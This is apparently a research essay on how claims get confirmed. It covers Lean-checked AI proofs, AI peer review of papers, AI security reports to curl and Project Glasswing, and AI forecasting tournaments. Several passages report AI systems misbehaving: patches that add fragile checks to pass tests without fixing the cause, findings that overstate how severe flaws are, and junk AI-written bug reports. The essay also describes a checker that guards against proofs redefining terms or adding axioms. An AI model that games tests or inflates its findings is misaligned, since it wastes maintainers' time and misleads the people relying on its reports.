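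First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published, gives a better idea of how much labour such grading takes. In its second round, thirty experts refereed 39 proofs (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Each proof had two or three referees, which means between 78 and 117 reports, and every new AI system needs a new set.

AI can now produce proofs much faster than people can referee them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Liu reports that within days the company had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. In 11 of the manuscripts, an AI checking tool that Liu describes as one of "our systems" found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed. We can't work out an error rate for all 722 from these 11, because they may not be typical and some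 of the mistakes may be minor.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a proof so that a person doesn't have to. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, AI systems get a formal statement of an open problem and have to prove or disprove it in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. The best of five systems, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% of the 68 problems, and the others solved none. Nobody has to referee the accepted proofs, because a program called Comparator checks that the submitted theorem is identical to a trusted copy, that the AI hasn't redefined any of the theorem's terms or added an axiom, and that Lean's kernel accepts the whole proof when rechecking it from scratch.

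People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what it should. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces most defects in Lean test sets to the translation into formal statements. One error it mentions is using the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) in place of the integers, which include negative numbers. "Some number plus 5 equals 3" is true of the integers, since −2 works, but false of the natural numbers. Lean would accept a proof of the integer version or a disproof of the natural-number version, without any sign that someone had used the wrong one.

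In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI translations into Lean differ from the original papers. Their AI agents translated 20 papers on mathematical optimisation, and all 20 translations passed Lean's checks with no gaps in the proofs. Four experts then compared 494 definitions, theorems and other items with the originals and found 21 (about 4%) that didn't match. In one paper, 6 of the 24 items were wrong. The agents were allowed to add missing assumptions when a proof kept failing, and in one case they assumed key facts they should have derived.

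Careful, experienced people also make such mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand, and reviewed each one in depth. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of them, which the team confirmed and fixed. The experts who checked the *Paper2Lean* translations may also have missed some mistakes, so the true figure there could be higher than 4%.

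The audits also found that 7 of the 50 published papers left out an assumption that their theorem needed. In one of them, the theorem gives a multiple of log ℓ as the upper limit on a positive quantity. If ℓ = 1, that limit is zero, which a positive quantity must exceed. The theorem as printed is therefore false, and a reader can confirm this in seconds. But the authors never meant to include ℓ = 1, and adding "ℓ is at least 2" repairs the statement. Browning and colleagues call nearly all of these slips trivial. A critic who reported all seven would be right every time but might not have found any material error.

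Some problems have no agreed meaning to translate into Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how AI systems produced a Lean proof for a problem whose wording on the website was too vague to show what Erdős had intended. A larger dispute followed OpenAI's proof in September 2026 that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, but Liu reports that critics dispute whether the formal statement matches the informal one, an objection that more lines of checked proof can't answer.

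However, proof attempts can help expose a bad translation. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the maintainers of a public collection of formal conjectures regularly run AI provers on it. An unexpected solution can lead them to revise the statement, since an easy proof of a supposedly hard problem is a good reason to suspect that the problem was mistranslated. By October 2026, the collection had 3,604 statements and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections of such errors.

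### A refutation that fits on three lines

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that take a point with coordinates *x*, *y* and *z* to another point by means of polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes it out:

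f₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

f₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

f₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. Anyone with school algebra can check the three points. For the second, f₃ is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, which matches the third coordinate of (−1/4, 0, 0). The determinant takes longer by hand, but a computer can expand it immediately.

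Mathematicians had failed for 87 years to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which would be a polynomial map that merges points and has a non-zero constant determinant. Maps with only one of these two properties are easy to write down. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes a comment from 2017 that, for all anyone knew, some smart undergraduate could write down a counterexample. Once one was found, checking it took about a day. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that someone had checked the result in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in Isabelle, a different proof checker, on 20 July.

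Alpöge's counterexample needs only arithmetic to check, unlike Carlos Simpson's, which depended on a long argument and took mathematicians fifteen years to accept.

*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) shows that the map's construction works in every dimension above two. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open, and Liu writes that experts mostly care about that case. The three lines also did not explain why the conjecture fails, but another mathematician, David Speyer, gave a geometric explanation four days later.

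Few open problems can be tested this quickly. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority require a proof of a general statement, so a computer could not settle them by checking a single object.

### How many errors reviewers notice

Outside mathematics, the main check on most research claims is peer review, in which a journal asks a few experts to comment on a paper before publication. Experimenters have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers notice.

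In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the medical journal BMJ took a paper the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report mentioned an average of two. Ten years later Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 607 BMJ reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors, or 29%, in the first paper. Some of them then received training, which made little difference. The averages for the later papers were 2.7 and 3.0.

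Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If two reviewers each had a 29% chance of noticing any given error, independently of each other, they would catch about half the errors between them. In practice they would catch fewer, because both tend to notice the same easy ones. These averages also can't be used to work out the hit rate, since they leave out the objections that reviewers made to sound parts of the papers.

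AI systems now catch more than this in similar tests, though with different papers and different errors.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. GPT-5.5's score depends heavily on Litvak's choice of errors. The models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made a harder one.

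Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Letting the AI produce evidence helped. In astrophysics, one Claude model caught 91% of the numerical errors when it could run code and 79% when it had the same instructions but could not. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, which had to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 47% of the planted citation errors in that field, while no other system caught more than 27%.

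Planted errors may differ from the ones that authors make. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) avoids this problem by using 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors with a single request. The same model caught 12% of the planted errors in astrophysics, so recall evidently depends as much on the errors and the instructions as on the model.

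### How many of the AI's objections are right

The Google researchers conclude that a single AI review of each submission to a preprint server would have revealed more than half of the errors in those retracted papers. But the papers' authors would also have had to pick out the right objection from the rest of the review and believe it.

In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Nobody checked the other comments, some of which may have been right, since the papers also had flaws of their own. Litvak puts the cost at about four cents per error caught. If an author needed five minutes to assess each comment (an invented figure), all 512 would take almost 43 hours, or 36 minutes per planted error caught.

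In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker from GPT-5, in which one copy of the model looks for mistakes and a second copy removes false alarms. They checked all 316 of its objections to 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 (83%). That is very good for finished work, but it helped that the checker could report any slip, however small. It flagged something in 99% of the 2,500 papers it read. The researchers considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes, or 27% of all the objections, potentially substantive, meaning that they might change a result or mislead a typical reader.

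| Test | Share of planted errors found | Share of objections that were right | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 60% of 90 | 83% of 316 | The researchers themselves |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 71% in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning (Skepthical) | False-positive rate under 10% for most systems | AI panels and computer checks |
| Litvak | 71% of 100 (best system) | Not measured | An AI judge, with spot checks |

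The low false-positive rates in the second row call for some caution. An AI model first picked out the clear objections in each review and left out those that were tentative or open to interpretation, which are often the hardest to settle. AI panels and programs then judged whether the remaining objections were right, and the researchers compared this procedure with a human's judgement on only one paper. Objections to the mathematics were the main source of false alarms. Bianchi and colleagues had people check every objection, but those people had also built the checker, and independent experts might have been stricter.

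Outside experts sometimes disagree with the point of an AI criticism rather than its facts. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. One scientist objected that an AI reviewer had misunderstood a new method, which might be meant to nearly match the accuracy of existing methods with less computing rather than exceed it. The scientist wrote that the real weakness was that the authors hadn't clearly shown the saving. In another case, the AI identified numbers reported in the wrong order, which gave a physiologically impossible value. A reader can confirm the second criticism by looking at the numbers, but has to know the purpose of the research to assess the first.

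Software can also look for errors in reviews. *PremiseCheck* (2026) does this by comparing the factual premises of a reviewer's comment with the paper. In its set of reviews of language-processing papers, 4.8% of the comments contained a factual error. Errors were two to three times as common among the comments that the software flagged as most suspicious, so roughly 10% to 14% of its flags were right. As with false references, most flags are wrong because most comments have their facts right. A comment can have its facts right and still raise something unimportant, so the other 95% of comments were not necessarily good criticisms.

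### Can people predict which studies will fail?

In experimental fields, researchers can also test a finding by replicating it, which means repeating the study with new participants. If critics are right about which results are unreliable, the studies they doubt should fail to replicate more often than other studies.

In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues reported replications of 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, using samples about five times as large as the originals on average. Thirteen succeeded, meaning they found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Before the results were known, other researchers had traded bets on whether each replication would succeed. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) combined this project with three similar ones, covering 103 findings in total, and about half had replicated. Market prices predicted the outcome correctly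 for 73% of them. Surveys of researchers' opinions were nearly as accurate.

Adam Altmejd and colleagues (2019) trained a statistical model to predict whether studies would replicate, using features such as the sample size and the strength of the original result. It was right about 70% of the time on studies it hadn't seen. Even people with no training in the field have some ability to predict replication. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) gave 233 of them short descriptions of 27 studies, and they were right 59% of the time, or 67% if they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

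Doubts about a study help predict whether it will replicate, but they are far from reliable. About half of the findings replicated, so guessing would be right half the time, and the markets' accuracy was a little less than halfway between guessing and perfection. A correct forecast also doesn't require criticism, since the statistical model can predict that a study will fail to replicate from its small size and weak result, without identifying any mistake in it.

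A failed replication shows even less about whether a particular objection was right. Suppose one critic says that an experiment had too few participants, another that the researchers tried several analyses and reported the best one, and a third that participants could guess the hypothesis. If the replication finds nothing, each critic can claim to have been right, but the result doesn't show which objections were correct. They may all be wrong, because the effect may be real but depend on the country or the decade. A replication can also fail by chance. If it has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, it will miss that effect one time in ten.

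A finding can also replicate even when an objection to it is correct. If participants could guess the hypothesis in the original experiment, they can guess it again in an exact repeat and produce the same misleading result. To test that objection, researchers would have to run two versions of the experiment, one of which hides the hypothesis, and see whether the effect disappears in that version.

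Rerunning a paper's code on its original data takes less work than collecting new data, but it often isn't possible. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an estimate that only 26% of 204 papers in *Science* were reproducible this way. Many of the others failed because data or code was missing, so readers can't tell whether those papers contain errors.

### Who pays for the confirmation

These fields differ in whether a short witness exists, in how long confirmation takes and in who has to do the work.

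| What needs confirming | Short witness | Time | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterexample like Alpöge's | The map and three points | About a day for the formal checks | Almost no cost |
| A proof in Lean | None needed for the proof, none available for the meaning of the statement | Computer time, plus expert reading of the statement | Mostly whoever writes the formal proof |
| A proof in ordinary prose | Only if the proof is wrong | Often months | Referees, or experts working for the AI developer |
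| An alleged error in a paper | Often for arithmetic and citations, rarely for judgements about method | From minutes to a new experiment | The authors and editors who read the criticism |
| A doubt about whether an effect is real | None | Months or years | The team that repeats the study |

With Lean, the person making a claim does most of the work of confirming it, because they have to supply a proof that a computer can check. AI review of papers can leave most of that work to the person reading the review, since a report costs cents to produce but takes hours to read. A journal could reduce this imbalance by asking for evidence with each objection, such as the code that gives a different total or the passage in the cited paper that contradicts the claim. This would work for many numerical and citation errors, but less well for the omissions that every system in Litvak's test missed, because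 a reader can confirm that a statement is absent but only the authors know whether they left out a measure.

The work of replicating a study usually falls to a team other than its author or critic. That team needs money and participants, often many more than the original study had, and its result may not settle the dispute. Most published studies are therefore never replicated, and many criticisms of them remain neither confirmed nor refuted.

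## How often are reported software faults real?

Developers can settle a report of a software fault in minutes, because whoever found the fault can send a script that triggers it. The developers run the script and see whether the program misbehaves. A doubt about a published study, by contrast, may take years and a new experiment to settle. Habryka, who thinks most critiques require a long exchange, makes an exception for security.

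One such report concerned curl, a free data-transfer program used in phones, cars and televisions. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, explains that a malicious server could make curl keep using memory it had already released. In rare conditions, the server could then run its own code on the user's machine. Luna Tong of Anthropic found the flaw with the company's AI scanning service, OSS Scanner, and reported it on 15 September 2026 with a package containing everything needed to reproduce it. The curl team confirmed it within hours, although it was one of the worst flaws in curl for years and was in a program of about 176,000 lines of code.

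After the developers fix a fault, they can turn the script into a permanent test that shows whether the fix works and whether the fault returns. If the reporter doesn't supply a script, someone who receives the report has to write one.

But a script shows only what a program does, so people may still disagree about what it should do. In May 2026 curl received an analysis by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the security team spent hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes and one was an ordinary bug.

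A dispute over another bug lasted much longer. curl could wrongly accept a website's security certificate if the site's address began with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. Nobody disputed that the bug was real, and the developers fixed it in December 2025, but they declined to list it as a vulnerability because an attack would have needed a series of very unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes, which contacted the developers in February, May and June before agreeing with them.

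### What happened to curl's reports

Up to 2024, about 15% of the security reports that curl received described real vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) gives a rate of about 5% for 2025 up to early July, and the rate for the whole year was below 5%. In *High-Quality Chaos*, written in April 2026, Stenberg reported that the rate had returned to 15% to 16%.

The number of reports more than doubled in 2025 and had roughly doubled again by spring 2026, so the recovery is less reassuring than it sounds. The table shows what this implies, with the earlier yearly number set at 100.

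| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2024 | 100 | About 15% | 15 | 85 |
| 2025 | Over 200 | Under 5% | About 10 | About 190 |
| Spring 2026 (yearly rate) | Over 400 | 15–16% | About 62 | About 338 |

The hit rate returned to its old level, but the number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities roughly quadrupled. Those reports were better than before, though, because more of them identified an ordinary bug.

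Reports that were recognisably AI-written junk, or "slop", explain only part of the fall in 2025. They made up about 20% of the total, and without them the hit rate would still have been only about 6%. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", though he suspected that AI had written some of it. Asking the reporter questions didn't always help. In a talk that the Linux news site LWN covered, he said that a maintainer who does so may get a chatbot's apology in reply, and end up talking to a bot through a human go-between.

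Reporters also had little to lose by submitting false reports. Since 2019 curl had paid over $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. At a 5% hit rate, a report earned about $55 on average, and an AI model could write one in minutes. A rejected report lowered the reporter's reputation on HackerOne, the website that handled the submissions, but anyone could open a new account.

The payments stopped on 31 January, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) had announced. Reports moved to another website for a month, and when they returned to HackerOne in March, the slop had largely gone. Better AI models were probably a large part of the reason. Their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*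 (2026). More than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same improvement in reports, which the end of curl's payments can't explain.

Writing a reproduction used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a vulnerability, but Stenberg says that with the tools it now takes "a prompt or two". The reports have also become very long, and reading them takes up some of the time that a good reproduction saves.

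Stenberg's figures also give a rough idea of how much time checking takes. In 2025 each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. If three people spend an hour each, a hit rate of 5% means 60 hours of work per vulnerability, and a hit rate of 15.5% means about 19. The weekly workload doubles if twice as many reports arrive, whatever the hit rate. For real vulnerabilities, someone also has to write a fix, find out which versions are affected and publish a warning. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, describes a week in April in which seven reports arrived and one proved to be a vulnerability. He adds that very few reporters help to fix what they find.

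### Forty-five findings and five vulnerabilities

In late October 2026 curl signed up for OSS Scanner, the service that had found the serious flaw Tong reported. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains that enrolled projects receive the AI's findings before any person has reviewed them. On 5 November curl received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities. Each came with a report and a reproduction, and many with a suggested fix. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's initial verdicts.

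| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The finding in the last row was wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the reported vulnerability into correct code.

The email claimed vulnerabilities, and by that standard the scanner's hit rate is 11%. It is 91% if any real fault counts. About 43% of the other reports curl received in 2026 described ordinary bugs. If another 15% or so described vulnerabilities, nearly six in ten identified something real. Compared with those reports, the scanner was much better at finding faults and somewhat worse at finding vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the scanner's reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

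Most of the 36 bugs probably weren't material security errors. The scanner tends to find problems that no user has ever run into, often by combining options in ways that nobody would. But curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. It can be hard to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability, even for one person on one day. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, reported that he had confirmed a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then decided that it was just a bug.

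Confusing real faults with vulnerabilities can make a critic look much worse than it is. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reported that the curl team, which had not yet finished its review, had decided that 19 of the first 34 reports were not vulnerabilities. VulnCheck took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings were "true positives". But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as a true positive if an outside security firm confirms that it is real, even if the developers are unlikely to fix it. The comparable figure for curl is therefore 91%, which is close to Anthropic's.

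There is better evidence that the AI exaggerates how serious its findings are. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, mentions a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while the people who maintain the software gave those ratings to 51.3%. Trying to reproduce a crash can show whether it happens, but not how serious it is.

### OpenAI's code reviewer and the worth of a comment

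Developers can also use AI to criticise a change before it becomes part of a program. An early attempt, OpenAI's CriticGPT from June 2024, was a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT, including bugs that people had inserted on purpose. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

CriticGPT dealt with simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which can search the whole code base and run the program. In tests, GPT-5 found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms with this kind of access than when given only the changed lines. By October 2025 the successor was reviewing over 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI.

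The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding model, Codex, had written entirely by itself. Authors edited the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on changes written by people. These percentages are only a rough guide to how often the comments were correct. An author may ignore a correct comment because the fault is trivial, or make a harmless edit to satisfy a mistaken one. They also leave out faults the reviewer missed, so we can't conclude that the other 64% of the AI-written changes had no faults.

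Trębacz and colleagues measured recall by taking faults that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then counting how many the new version found again. It found a large share of the serious ones, using a small fraction of the computing effort needed to write the code. But this test favours the reviewer, because it leaves out faults that both versions tend to overlook. It also couldn't show whether any new faults the reviewer reported were real.

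The result supports the view that finding many of the faults in a program takes less computing than writing it. It doesn't show that certifying a program takes little computing, since that would require finding the rest of the faults. Recall also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as the researchers reduced the effort. This may be because the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the AI-written code, and it tends to miss some of the kinds of faults it makes, but AI-written faults may also be harder to find in general.

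The designers deliberately accepted lower recall for a higher hit rate, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They give a formula for what a comment is worth. If *h* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the extra cost of a false alarm, then:

worth = *h* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *h*) × *F*

Everyone who reads the comment pays *V*, whether or not it is correct. The worth is above zero when:

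*h* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose catching a real fault saves 60 minutes of later work, checking each comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. Checking comments then saves time overall only if more than 15/65 of them, or about 23%, identify real faults. The average comment would save about 15 minutes if 46% did, and waste 8 or 9 minutes if only 10% did.

A reproduction makes a comment quicker to check. If it cuts checking from 10 minutes to 2, comments save time overall when more than about 11% of them are correct, so the reviewer can raise points they are less sure of. A correct comment about something trivial can still waste time. If reading the comment takes 10 minutes and fixing the misspelt note it points out in the code saves only one, the comment loses 9 minutes.

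Whether the 45 curl findings were worth having depends on how much fixing an ordinary bug is worth. With the same invented figures, each report wastes about 8 minutes on average if only vulnerabilities are worth anything, but gains about 8 if fixing an ordinary bug is worth 15 minutes. The real figures are certainly different, since long reports take more than 10 minutes to check and a vulnerability in a program as widely used as curl can do far more than an hour's worth of damage. But Stenberg seems to be making a similar calculation. He is glad to have the bugs reported, but says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

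The right balance also depends on who has to check the reported faults. When OpenAI trains models to write code, its automated checks can raise many false alarms because no developer has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues therefore build the training checks and the reviewer separately.

### More real flaws than people can fix

A report can be correct, easy to confirm and about a fault worth fixing, but still wait because nobody has time for it. Anthropic has used its models to search for flaws in widely used open-source software, partly through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, given below as of 2 November.

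| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The first delay is in reviewing. Five-sixths of the possible flaws had not been reviewed, so the 94.2% figure does not directly cover them. The second delay is in reporting the flaws that the firms have confirmed. Fewer than a third of the 6,009 had reached maintainers after review. Some of the rest had already been reported, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

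The last delay is in fixing the faults. By Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 findings they had received, or about 12%. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck that puts the share at about 4%. Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger, which left 217 marked as fixed, 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, and 193 not yet reported.

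According to KIberblick, the figures differ because Garrity counted only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, whereas Anthropic also counts fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. The higher figure is therefore probably the better one, but even by that count, seven in eight reports have no fix. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its report by advertising its product.

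Some of the unfixed reports may be wrong, especially among the 3,225 that outside firms hadn't reviewed. But even if all 629 fixes were for reviewed reports, at least 1,233 reported flaws that a security firm had confirmed were still unfixed. Many of these reports may have been recent, since well over half of the ledger's entries appeared in the two months after early September. However, the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 in that time.

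KIberblick's own flaw-finding project checks every finding and attaches a demonstration before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. However, the project is promoting its own method, and 120 reports put far less strain on maintainers than five thousand. The result is consistent with careful checking and fewer reports both helping, but it can't show which matters more.

curl's developers have tried several ways to cope. They refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with support contracts, and spent the month on work they had neglected. Since 26 October they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that others can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that this doesn't reduce the work each report needs, and that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix.

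AI could help fix faults too, but models are less reliable at writing correct fixes than at finding faults. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex vulnerabilities under varying conditions. A repair succeeded only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and made no unwanted changes. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the routes of attack, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Some of the fixes suggested for curl's 45 findings were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still waiting to be fixed when Stenberg published the results.

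## How are forecasts and criticisms of forecasts checked?

Nobody can check today whether a forecast about next year is right, and even the outcome doesn't always show whether it was. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good, because events with a 70% chance don't happen 30% of the time.

### Scoring a forecast and an objection to it

Tournament organisers score forecasters over many questions. The best-known measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

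If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the score will on average be:

expected score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second part is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Using the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, would reward exaggeration. If the true chance is 70%, that difference averages 0.42 for someone who says 70% and 0.30 for someone who says 100%.

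We can score an objection the same way as a forecast only if it implies a different probability. "You've ignored the error in the polls" may be true without changing the forecast, since the error could favour either side. Someone who says "That's too high" hasn't told us how much lower the probability should be.

Suppose one person says 70%, a critic says 50%, and the true chance is 70%. Their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.25, where lower is better. On a single question, the forecaster does better by 0.16 if the event happens, but there is a 30% chance that it doesn't, in which case the critic does better by 0.24. The average difference is 0.04 in the forecaster's favour, with a standard deviation of about 0.183. Over *n* independent questions of this kind, the standard error (the typical random variation in the average) is 0.183/√*n*, so it takes about 84 questions for the expected gap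 to reach twice its standard error.

Even with 84 questions, the observed gap will fall short of that mark about half the time, and an 80% chance of reaching it requires about 170 questions. If the critic had said 60%, 336 questions would be needed instead of 84. The questions must also be independent, and fifty questions about one election provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than fifty. Luck can easily decide small tournaments. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a perfect forecaster would lose a 50-question tournament to a noticeably noisier one 24% of the time.

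### AI forecasters and the best human ones

The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI systems with people in six tournaments, using questions whose answers nobody knew yet. In 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered some of the same questions as a team of the ten best bots, which couldn't see the Pros' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score for each season. A negative score means the Pros did better.

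| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave a 57% chance to what happened when the Pros gave it 70%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8%.

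The two teams' results are now too close to show which is better, but that doesn't prove the teams are equal. The spring comparison covered 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The bots were behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on numerical ones, but only 9 questions were multiple-choice and 21 were numerical. Individual Pros remain hard to beat. They took the top four places in the summer, but held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

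The other main test is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025 the superforecasters were ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, and the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

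ForecastBench has two kinds of question. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from records such as share prices, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters on those by May. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on these too.

The human side of this comparison is weak, however, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the institute relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty to compare the results. Good Judgment objects to this in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. It also quotes a superforecaster's warning that if enough AI systems take the test, one will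 eventually pass by chance. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Other results support rough parity. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August, bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these bots, but the standings are public.

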